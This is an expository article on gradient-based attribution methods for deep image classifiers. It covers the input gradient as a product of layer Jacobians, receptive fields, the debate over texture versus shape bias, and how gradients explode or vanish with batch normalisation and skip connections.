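# Gradient explosion and compounding error in attributions through very deep networks

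## Attribution, gradients and the layers of a deep network

An attribution is a score meant to measure how much one part of a neural network's input, such as a pixel, or one value inside the network contributed to a chosen output. Researchers use attributions to find out what a classifier relies on, for instance whether a network that labels a photograph "boat" used the boat or the water around it. Many methods start from the output and pass a signal back through the layers, one at a time, until it reaches the pixels. In a very deep network this takes dozens or hundreds of steps, so distortions that hardly matter in a single step can compound and dominate the result.

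*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the task formally. A network turns an input of N numbers into a set of outputs. The user picks one output, and the method returns N attributions, one per input number. When the input is an image, the attributions are arranged in the same layout to form an attribution map, usually a heatmap with red for parts that raised the output and blue for parts that lowered it.

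### The parts of a convolutional network

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across this input. At every position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant, called the bias. The results of one filter form a feature map, or channel. A layer with 64 filters therefore produces 64 channels, which the next layer takes as its input.

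A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows the convolution. It replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, and its outputs are called activations. Each ReLU acts like a switch that is on or off depending on the image. Pooling layers shrink the feature maps. For example, max-pooling over 2 × 2 windows keeps the largest of four values, which halves the width and height. At the end, one or more fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the values from the previous layer, produce one score per class, called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

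Later networks added batch normalisation, which *Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced to normalise activations relative to the statistics of the training data. The layer subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current small batch of images, which may not represent the whole dataset, as *Normalization Propagation* (2016) objects. In the finished network the mean and standard deviation are constants, so the layer multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. It multiplies a backward signal by the same factor, which is large wherever the standard deviation was small.

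He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that adding layers to a plain network could make it less accurate. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the error was 27.94% with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34. The deeper network also had a higher error on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause. They then introduced skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, y = F(x) + x, where F stands for the block's convolutions. This reduced the error at 34 layers to 25.03%. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) analysed why skip connections help. If the skip path carries its input unchanged and nothing follows the addition, forward and backward signals can travel directly between any two blocks. The original design doesn't meet the second condition, because a ReLU follows each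 addition.

"Very deep" has meant different things. In 2015, He and colleagues used the term for earlier models with sixteen to thirty layers. Their own networks had up to 152 layers on ImageNet and more than 1,000 on a dataset of small images. Three networks recur in the literature on attribution. VGG-16 is one of the configurations compared in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), and the other two come from He and colleagues.

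| Network | Arrangement of the layers that have weights | Batch normalisation | Skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 13 convolutional, 3 fully connected | no | no |
| ResNet-50 | 1 convolutional, 16 blocks of 3 convolutions, 1 fully connected | yes | yes |
| ResNet-152 | 1 convolutional, 50 blocks of 3 convolutions, 1 fully connected | yes | yes |

The names count only layers with weights. A backward signal in ResNet-152 also crosses the normalisation and ReLU steps between them.

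### Two questions about one prediction

Someone looking at an attribution map may want to know how the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, or how much of the output the pixel accounts for. The two are easy to confuse. Ancona and colleagues call the first a local attribution and the second a global one, and illustrate the difference with a model that predicts capital after ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The local attributions are the effects per dollar, 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the global attributions are $105,000 and $10,000, and the ranking is reversed.

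In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) use sensitivity to explain "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contributions to explain "what makes this image a car?". Squared gradients, a common measure of sensitivity, sum to the squared length of the gradient, which describes how steeply the output varies around the image, whereas contributions should sum to the output itself. In a linear classifier, a pixel's contribution is its value times its weight, while its sensitivity is the squared or absolute weight, regardless of the pixel's value (*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, 2016).

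In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured how far sensitivities and contributions differ in a trained network. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable example of chaos. They computed contributions by multiplying the gradient by the input, or by closely related rules, and compared them with sensitivities at 500 points for every pair of input and output. The signed correlation was practically zero, between −0.08 and 0.02, and rose to at most 0.35 when they ignored signs. The signed correlation was low partly because the inputs were standardised, so some were negative, and multiplying by a negative input flips the sign of the score. A network with three inputs is very different from an image classifier, but pixel values also take both signs once the average colour has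 been subtracted, as it is in VGG-16.

A contribution also needs a point of comparison. Saying that a pixel contributes 3 units to a logit is a claim about what the logit would have been without that pixel, which usually means with its value set to zero. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour, zero represents that average, so a pixel close to it gets a small score even if the network depends heavily on that pixel.

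### The input gradient as a product

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the input gradient to large image classifiers. They computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass and displayed its magnitude as a "saliency map". Their network had only five convolutional layers. They used the logit rather than the probability because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They gave this reason when discussing how to generate images that typify a class, but it also applies to saliency maps, since the gradient of a probability mixes evidence for the chosen class with evidence against the others.

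The input gradient is a product with one factor per layer. Write x for the image, h₁ for the activations after the first layer, h₂ for those after the second, and S for the logit that the last layer, layer n, produces. The Jacobian Jₖ of layer k is a matrix whose entries state how much each output of the layer changes per unit change in each of its inputs. By the chain rule,

∂S/∂x = Jₙ · Jₙ₋₁ · … · J₂ · J₁

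Jₙ is a single row, since it concerns one logit. A program starts with that row and multiplies it by one Jacobian after another. It never writes the matrices out, and for good reason: the Jacobian of VGG-16's first layer, with 150,528 inputs and about 3.2 million outputs, would have some 480 billion entries, nearly all zero. Each component has a cheap backward step instead:

- Convolution: convolve the signal with the flipped filter.
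- ReLU: let the signal through where the unit was on, and set it to zero elsewhere.
- Max-pooling: send the signal to the position that held the largest value.
- Batch normalisation in a finished network: multiply by the channel's fixed factor.
- Skip connection: add an unchanged copy of the signal to what comes back through the block, so that the Jacobian is that of F plus the identity matrix.

Ancona and colleagues expand the same product into a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path's term in the derivative is the product of its weights and the slopes of its nonlinearities. In ResNet-152, a signal can go through or around each of 50 blocks, which gives 2⁵⁰ routes, about a million billion, without counting the channels and positions inside each block. The gradient is what remains after the positive and negative terms cancel.

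### Sensitivity on either side of a layer

Cutting the chain after layer k splits its factors into two groups. The factors on the input side, Jₖ · … · J₁, give the layer's forward sensitivity, which is how much its activations change when the image changes slightly. The factors on the output side, Jₙ · … · Jₖ₊₁, give its backward sensitivity, which is the gradient at that layer. The input gradient is the backward sensitivity times the forward sensitivity, wherever the cut falls. Moving the cut from layer 5 to layer 40 moves 35 factors from the output side to the input side but does not change the product.

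Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, borrow two terms from neuroscience to describe a hidden unit's contribution. The unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Its contribution depends on both, but its activation reflects only the receptive field. They point out that in ResNet-50, a highly active unit can lower the chosen logit.

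The simplest score that accounts for a unit's effect on the output is gradient times activation, which multiplies the gradient at a unit by the unit's value. At the input layer, this is gradient times input. Grad-CAM also combines gradients with activations, but it stops the backward pass at a late layer. Melander and colleagues warn that gradient times activation is noisy when the gradient is taken at a single point.

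### A two-layer example

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden ReLU units, one logit and no biases:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)
- S = −h₁ + 2h₂ + 4h₃

Here the subscripts number the units of the one hidden layer. Let x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 1. In the forward pass the sums inside the ReLUs are 5, 8 and −5, so the activations are 5, 8 and 0, and the logit is −5 + 16 + 0 = 11.

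The backward pass starts with the gradients at the three hidden units, which are −1, 2 and 4. The third unit is off, so it passes back zero. Multiplying the other two gradients by their units' weights and summing gives (−1)(1) + (2)(1) = 1 for x₁ and (−1)(−1) + (2)(2) = 5 for x₂. The input gradient is (1, 5), and gradient times input is (6, 5). The logit is five times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁, but x₁ has the larger contribution.

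Melander and colleagues show how to split such scores by hidden unit and input at once. Each cell below is the product of the gradient at the hidden unit, the unit's forward sensitivity to the input, and the input's value.

| Hidden unit | Share through x₁ | Share through x₂ | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −6 | 1 | −5 |
| h₂ | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 5 | 11 |

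The row sums are the contributions of the hidden units, the column sums are those of the inputs, and both sets add up to the logit. Montavon and colleagues prove that gradient times input always sums to the output in a ReLU network without biases. This equality fails when there are biases. Adding a bias of −2 to h₂ lowers the logit to 7, but the input gradient stays at (1, 5) and the scores still sum to 11. VGG-16 has biases, and batch normalisation's shifts act like biases, so in the networks people use, the scores sum only approximately to the output.

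Multiplying all first-layer weights in the example by 10 and dividing all output weights by 10 leaves the network's function, input gradient and gradient times activation unchanged, but makes the gradient at the hidden layer ten times smaller and the forward sensitivity ten times larger. The size of a gradient at a middle layer is therefore weak evidence of anything until one knows the scale of the activations there.

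With the original weights, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the logit from 11 to 8. Based on its score of 6, the logit would fall to 5. The difference of 3 is a linearisation error. It arises because h₁ switches off and h₃ switches on as x₁ falls, and the gradient computed at x₁ = 6 does not reflect either change.

Gradient times input matters because other attribution methods are closely related to it. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that if a model is smooth enough, any method satisfying three common requirements equals gradient times input plus a remainder. This result has limits, since the remainder may be large and a ReLU network is not smooth where a unit switches on or off. The paper also cites earlier findings that popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, behave much like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient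 along a path from a baseline to the input. Ancona and colleagues prove that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's value backward instead of its slope, equals gradient times input on ReLU networks under LRP's basic rule.

Depth causes four separate failures. In gradient explosion, the gradient's size grows exponentially with the number of layers it has passed through. In gradient shattering, the gradients at different inputs become less correlated as depth grows, regardless of their size. Compounding error builds up when a method uses a local slope in place of a whole contribution at one layer after another. Late-layer information is lost when a backward rule produces nearly the same map regardless of what the late layers have computed.

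## What early and late layers respond to

In a trained image classifier, units near the input respond to edges and patches of colour. Units near the output respond to patterns that help tell one class from another, such as dog faces or wheels. What makes a unit respond is distinct from what its response predicts, so the common summary that layers progress from texture to semantics is only partly right.

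### Texture, shape and semantic content

A low-level feature is a pattern a few pixels across, such as an edge, a corner or a boundary between two colours. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. By this definition, fur, gravel and many bottles side by side are textures, but a single bottle is not.

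Geirhos and colleagues use "shape" to mean the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. Local shape, such as the curve of a beak, differs from global shape, which is the overall outline and the arrangement of the parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) explains that global shape depends on exactly where the parts are, whereas a texture can look the same after its parts have shifted.

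Low-level features, textures and shapes are patterns of pixels, and semantic content is the kind of thing those patterns depict, such as a dog, a wheel or a kitchen. A late unit can therefore predict a class reliably and still respond only to that class's texture. When Geirhos and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 a close-up of elephant skin with no outline in view, it assigned 81.4% probability to "Indian elephant".

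### Why the hierarchy arises

A unit can respond only to its receptive field, the part of the image that reaches it through the layers below. The architecture determines the width of this field. Let r be the width in pixels and j the distance in the image between neighbouring units of the current layer. Both start at 1. A layer with a window k units wide increases r by (k − 1) × j, and a pooling layer that halves the resolution then doubles j.

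VGG-16 begins with two 3 × 3 convolutions, each of which adds 2 pixels to the width of the receptive field, so it grows from 1 to 5. Pooling adds 1 pixel and doubles the spacing between neighboring units to 2 pixels. Each of the next two convolutions then adds 4 pixels, for a total of 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. The same arithmetic gives the width after the last convolution of each stage, where a stage is a run of convolutions between pooling layers.

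| Stage of VGG-16 | Convolutions | Spacing of units (pixels) | Added by each convolution | Receptive field at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 92 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 32 | 196 |

A first-stage unit receives input from only 5 × 5 pixels, enough for an edge but not for a wheel in a normal photograph. A central unit at the end of stage 5 can receive input from about three quarters of the 224 × 224 image.

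These widths are upper limits, since pixels near the edge of a receptive field have little influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence by the derivative of a unit with respect to each pixel, which is its forward sensitivity. They call the region where this is not negligible the effective receptive field. (Usage varies: *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) applies the term to the whole region that could have any influence.)

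The centre of the receptive field dominates because more paths connect it to the top unit. In a network with a single row of pixels and three layers, with windows three units wide and all weights equal to 1, the seven pixels in the receptive field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the top unit. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

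Luo and colleagues proved that this profile approaches a bell curve as the number of layers increases. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows linearly. With equal weights and windows three units wide, the standard deviation after n layers is √(2n/3), which is 2 pixels in a 13-pixel field after 6 layers and 4 pixels in a 49-pixel field after 24.

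The proof assumes layers without nonlinearities, and extending it to ReLUs requires further simplifying assumptions. But the effect also appears in trained networks. In a residual network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, units in the top convolutional layer had a receptive field 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 afterwards.

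Pooling contributes to the hierarchy by spreading the units further apart, so every later filter covers more of the image, and by discarding some information about position. Max-pooling gives the same output wherever the largest value occurs in its window. By stage 5 of VGG-16, each channel has only 14 × 14 positions.

The class labels also shape what the layers learn. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it, so training pushes those activations towards values that let a weighted sum separate the classes. Early layers contribute to all 1,000 classes, and training does not directly push their activations to separate the classes in this way. Their filters also depend little on the task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, note that first layers tend to learn edge filters and colour blobs under very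 different training objectives, with or without labels.

### Evidence from three kinds of experiment

Zeiler and Fergus made the hierarchy familiar with the pictures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet and found the images that activated each channel most strongly. For each of a channel's nine strongest activations, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and passed the remaining one backward to the pixels. This backward pass was the same as the gradient's except at the ReLUs, where it set negative values of the backward signal to zero whether or not the unit had been active in the forward pass.

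Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to text and textures such as mesh. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 responded to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs in varied poses. There were exceptions even in layer 5, where one channel responded to the grass in the background. This was clear only from the projections, because the images that activated the channel seemed to have nothing in common.

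The pictures have two weaknesses as evidence. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objects that researchers interpret such visualisations subjectively, by inspecting them. The projection is also a modified backward pass, as *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) points out, so it can introduce its own distortions.

Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections by covering parts of an image with a grey square. A channel's activity fell sharply when the square hid the structure shown in its projection. In one photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 channel responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel, so activation was again a poor guide to a unit's effect on the output.

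In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual inspection with a score. They assembled images in which people had marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit (here a whole channel), they found the threshold that its activations exceed only 0.5% of the time and marked the image regions above it. They scored the unit on each concept by dividing the area where these regions overlapped the concept by the total area covered by either. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04.

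This criterion is lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 2,000, and they share 150, the score is 150/2,850, or 0.053, and the unit passes. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

In AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, colour and texture detectors dominated layers 1 and 2, and more object and part detectors appeared in layer 5. The evidence is weaker for the early layers, because human raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels in layer 1, compared with 71% in layer 5. The available colour and texture concepts fitted few of the units in layer 1.

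The same method shows that the detectors a network learns depend on its training labels. Bau and colleagues examined AlexNets trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. Even in their last convolutional layer, these networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors, so depth and large receptive fields were not enough to produce many of the latter. One network trained to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

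The method measures where a unit responds but not why, so a unit that responds to fur may count as a dog detector because its responses overlap with dogs. The labels also belong to single units. When Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a random rotation, which preserves all the information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

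Yosinski and colleagues tested whether features learned for some classes were useful for others. They split ImageNet's classes at random into two groups of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers above them on the other group. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from a network trained on the same group.

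Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, layer 3 slightly less well, and layers 4 to 7 clearly worse. Class-specific features caused only part of this loss. Performance also fell in the control, where the network was retrained on its original classes above frozen middle layers, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways the new layers could not relearn. This adaptation explained most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while class-specific features explained most of it at layers 6 and 7.

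By the last transferred layer, accuracy dropped by 8% when the classes were grouped at random, but by 25% when one group contained man-made things and the other natural ones. Late features were therefore specific to the kinds of classes in the training data, though the experiment does not show whether they were textures or shapes.

### Do late layers use texture or shape?

To separate the effects of shape and texture, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories, using only object and texture images that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The three deeper networks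 all relied on shape less than AlexNet, the shallowest.

The architecture does not force this preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made the original textures useless for classification. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed that a network can classify images well without using global shape. Brendel and Bethge modified ResNet-50 by replacing many 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions, which do not widen the receptive field. The resulting BagNet scores each small patch separately and averages the scores, so the arrangement of the patches has no effect. With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among its top five guesses for 87.6%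 of images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues tested. One BagNet often identified the tench, a fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for photographs.

A BagNet's last layers are class-specific even though each unit draws on a tiny part of the image. Ordinary networks resemble BagNets to varying degrees. Brendel and Bethge masked image patches separately and together, and found that in VGG-16, patches more than 30 pixels apart had nearly independent effects on the logit. Patches interacted more in deeper networks. VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on images scrambled by a texture-synthesis algorithm. But that algorithm matches statistics of a network's hidden activations, so it may preserve the features such networks use better than the features people use.

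More recent work disputes this interpretation. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of the experiment with conflicting cues:

- The transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of local shape.
- Texture covers the background as well as the object, so it is present over a larger area than the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

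Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape, and did the same with a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images, for 20 people and three of the twelve networks. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with text.

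| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. They also find that networks for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture, and those for medical images more on colour.

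However, the comparison between texture and local shape is uneven. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial seams, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. The tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about one in fifty possible 33-pixel patches fits inside a single tile. Even a BagNet, which ignores how patches are arranged, would receive mostly patches with seams. The fall to 27.6% is therefore not clear evidence that ResNet-50 uses shape.

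Two papers continue the dispute. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) supports part of the criticism, arguing that style transfer mixes the cues and makes them unequal in strength. It also proposes a new benchmark. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defends the original finding and argues that some researchers have mistaken sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. In its tests on simple, tightly controlled images, standard convolutional networks consistently favoured texture over global shape when the two conflicted.

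The size of the bias also varies between studies. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) reports a texture bias of 55.11% for an ordinary ResNet-50, well below the 77.9% that Geirhos and colleagues found. The two test setups may differ, however.

The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes, whereas Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts as shape. Both sets of results suggest that conventionally trained ImageNet networks depend heavily on patterns a few dozen pixels wide and much less on global shape. The networks may still contain shape information. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier findings that deeper layers contain it but the classifier does not use it consistently. A high attribution for a late unit associated with cats is therefore weak evidence that the network used the cat's outline.

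### Skip connections carry early features forward

In VGG-16, every feature must pass through each later convolution to reach the output. In a residual network, skip connections can carry an early feature past many blocks unless a later block cancels it or a ReLU removes it. One stage of ResNet-152 has 36 blocks, so a unit near the end of that stage may combine a feature computed dozens of blocks earlier with one computed just before it.

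Skip connections also shrink the effective receptive field, according to Luo and colleagues. In the earlier example of a row of pixels and a window with weights (1, 1, 1), adding the unchanged input turns the weights into (1, 2, 1). After two such layers, the central pixel has 6/16 of the total influence, compared with 3/9 without the skip connections.

The hierarchy persists despite this. Bau and colleagues found that the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 had detectors for more distinct concepts than that of any other architecture they compared. But in the middle of a residual network, a layer's number is a poor guide to its content, and layers at the same relative depth in VGG-16 and ResNet-152 may contain quite different features.

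### How sensitivity changes with depth

An early edge filter responds to almost any suitable contrast, wherever it occurs. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour on the right turns a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 into the responses 0, 0, 10, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 0, 10, so the third unit drops from 10 to 0. Halving the contrast would only halve the response.

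Max-pooling over pairs of these responses gives 0, 10 both before and after the shift. A longer shift would move the edge into another window and change the result, but each further pooling layer increases the tolerance to shifts.

Zeiler and Fergus shifted, scaled and rotated five images and measured how layers of their trained network responded. Small changes to the images greatly changed the activations of layer 1. In layer 7 the effect was smaller and grew roughly in proportion to the amount of shifting or scaling. The network's output was stable under shifting and scaling, but generally not under rotation.

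Late units respond to more specific patterns than early units do, and their responses depend less on where the pattern appears. A channel for dog faces responds strongly to few of the structures in a typical photograph, but it tolerates changes in the face's position and orientation. Early edge units are active across most photographs, whatever the subject. Their activations are the same whichever logit the user wants to explain, so an attribution map can distinguish between classes only through the signal propagated back from later layers.

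## Gradient explosion: how sensitivity grows with depth

Each Jacobian in the backward pass can lengthen or shorten the gradient. If most of them lengthen it, the gradient grows exponentially with the number of layers (explodes), and if most shorten it, the gradient shrinks exponentially (vanishes).

### Singular values and gain

A layer's gain is the length of the backward signal after it passes through the layer divided by its length before. Gains multiply across layers, so a gain slightly above or below 1 has a large effect when it repeats at many layers. A gain of 1.1 at each of 100 layers multiplies the signal by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by about 0.00003.

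The gain depends on the signal's direction. A Jacobian turns the circle of two-dimensional signals of length 1 into an ellipse, and in higher dimensions it turns a sphere into an ellipsoid. The Jacobian's singular values are half the lengths of the axes of this ellipse or ellipsoid. The gain never exceeds the largest singular value and, if the Jacobian is square, never falls below the smallest. Gradients therefore explode if every singular value at every layer is at least 1.1, and vanish if every one is at most 0.9. Most layers have some singular values above 1 and some below.

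For a signal in a random direction, the typical gain is the quadratic mean of the layer's singular values, which is the square root of the average of their squares. Suppose a layer has singular values of 2 and 0.5. It preserves area, since 2 × 0.5 = 1, but the quadratic mean is √((4 + 0.25)/2), or 1.46. Ten such layers with random rotations between them lengthen a signal about 43-fold.

*The exploding gradient problem demystified* (Philipp, Song and Carbonell, 2017) argues that explosion is so common because networks need to keep different inputs distinct. To do this, a network must roughly preserve volume, which depends on the geometric mean of its Jacobian's singular values. Gradient growth depends on their quadratic mean, which is larger unless all the singular values are equal. The proof assumes layers of constant width and smoothly distributed activations, so it doesn't rule out architectures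 that escape the problem.

### How initialisation steadies the gain

Training starts from random weights, whose scale determines the initial gain. He initialisation, named after Kaiming He, draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/m, where m is the number of inputs to the unit. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) briefly derives the effect of this initialisation on the activations.

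Let v be the variance of the values entering a ReLU. They are negative as often as positive, so the ReLU halves their mean square to v/2. Each unit in the next layer sums m products of a weight and an activation. The weights have variance 2/m, so each product has a mean square of (2/m) × (v/2) = v/m, and the sum has variance v again. When neighbouring layers have equal widths, the two effects also cancel in the backward pass, because the ReLU blocks half of the gradient and the weights double its mean square.

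The balance is sensitive to the numerator. If the variance were 3/m instead of 2/m, the gradient's mean square would grow by 50% at every layer and its length by 22%, so after 50 layers the gradient would be about 25,000 times longer.

### Batch normalisation without skip connections

Batch normalisation keeps activations at a steady scale, but at initialisation it makes gradients explode in networks without skip connections. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), Yang, Pennington and colleagues analysed very wide, fully connected networks with random weights. They proved that gradients explode with any activation function that makes all images in a batch equally similar at great depth. In their simulations, ReLU was such a function. Changing the scale of the weights doesn't help, because the normalisation divides that scale out again.

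For ReLU and large batches, the growth factor follows from a few steps:

1. After normalisation, a unit's values across the batch have mean 0 and variance 1. The ReLU reduces their mean square to 1/2, and because it removes the negative values, their mean rises to 1/√(2π), about 0.40.
2. The activations of different images now share a positive part. Take random weights with variance 1/m, which preserve the mean square. Each weighted sum in the next layer then has a part common to all images, with mean square 1/(2π), or 0.16, and a part that varies between images, with variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.34. This assumes that the normalised values of different images are nearly uncorrelated, as they are in deep layers of such networks.
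3. The next normalisation subtracts the common part and divides the rest by its standard deviation, √0.34, or 0.58.
4. In the backward pass, the ReLU halves the signal's squared length, the weights preserve it on average, and the division by 0.58 multiplies it by 1/0.34. The result is π/(π − 1), or about 1.467.

Yang and colleagues state this rate for the squared length, so the length grows by √1.467, or about 1.21, per layer, and by a factor of about 14,500 after 50 layers. Simulations of 200 random networks matched the theory. Without ReLUs there is no shared positive part, and the growth nearly disappears in large batches.

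The explosion also limited training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks deeper than about 50 layers failed to train, whatever the batch size.

However, people compute attributions for trained networks, where the gradients looked different. After a single training step, the layers that had received the largest gradients had much larger weights. Larger weights before a normalisation layer do not change its output, but they shrink the gradient behind it. As a result, the gradients evened out over many layers, and in the deepest networks they then vanished towards the input. In VGG-19 with batch normalisation, the ratio of gradient size to weight size was about the same in every layer after ten passes through the training data. The factor of 1.21 therefore cannot be used to estimate the gradient in a trained classifier.

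### Sensitivity in relative terms

The size of a gradient depends on the units in which a layer expresses its activations. Philipp and colleagues remove this dependence with the gradient scale coefficient. For an earlier layer with activations a and a later layer with activations b, it is

‖J‖ × |a| / |b|

where J is the Jacobian between the two layers, ‖J‖ is the quadratic mean of its singular values, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the activation vectors. If a random 1% change in a typically changes b by 5%, the coefficient is 5.

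In experiments on seven types of fully connected network with 50 weight layers, random weights and noise as input, sensitivity grew exponentially with depth in four types. These included networks with batch normalisation followed by ReLU, even though the scale of the activations stayed stable. Sensitivity did not explode in plain ReLU networks with He initialisation, but their activations became so similar across inputs that, beyond about layer 25, nearly every ReLU was either on for almost all inputs or off for almost all of them. The later layers were therefore practically linear.

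Training did not remove the explosion by this measure. In the four exploding types, the coefficient fell while only the top layers were training, then returned to its original value or exceeded it. This is consistent with the finding that gradients even out, because rescaling that leaves the network's predictions unchanged does not affect the coefficient. When weights grow before a normalisation layer, the gradient shrinks and the activations grow by the same factor, so the coefficient stays the same. Relative sensitivity can therefore still grow exponentially with depth when gradients are the same size at every layer. The evidence comes from narrow, fully connected networks that classified poorly, and it may not apply to a good convolutional classifier.

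### Skip connections and the length of paths

Skip connections change the effect of batch normalisation. In a residual network with He initialisation and no normalisation, the convolutions in each block produce an output with the same variance as their input. De and Smith show that adding the input back to this output doubles the variance at every block. After 50 blocks the variance has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, so the activations are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as large.

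With normalisation inside each block, the block's convolutions add about 1 to the variance, so the variance entering block ℓ is about ℓ. The normalisation divides by √ℓ, which shrinks the backward signal through the convolutions by the same factor. If the backward signals through and around the block are uncorrelated, their squared lengths add, and the block multiplies the gradient's squared length by roughly 1 + 1/ℓ. Over 50 blocks these factors multiply to 51, so the gradient's length grows only about sevenfold.

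De and Smith tested the explanation by removing batch normalisation and multiplying each block's convolutional output by a trainable number. When this number started at 1, networks with 100 layers failed to train. When it started at one over the square root of the number of blocks, a 1,000-layer network reached 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), compared with 94.6% for batch normalisation.

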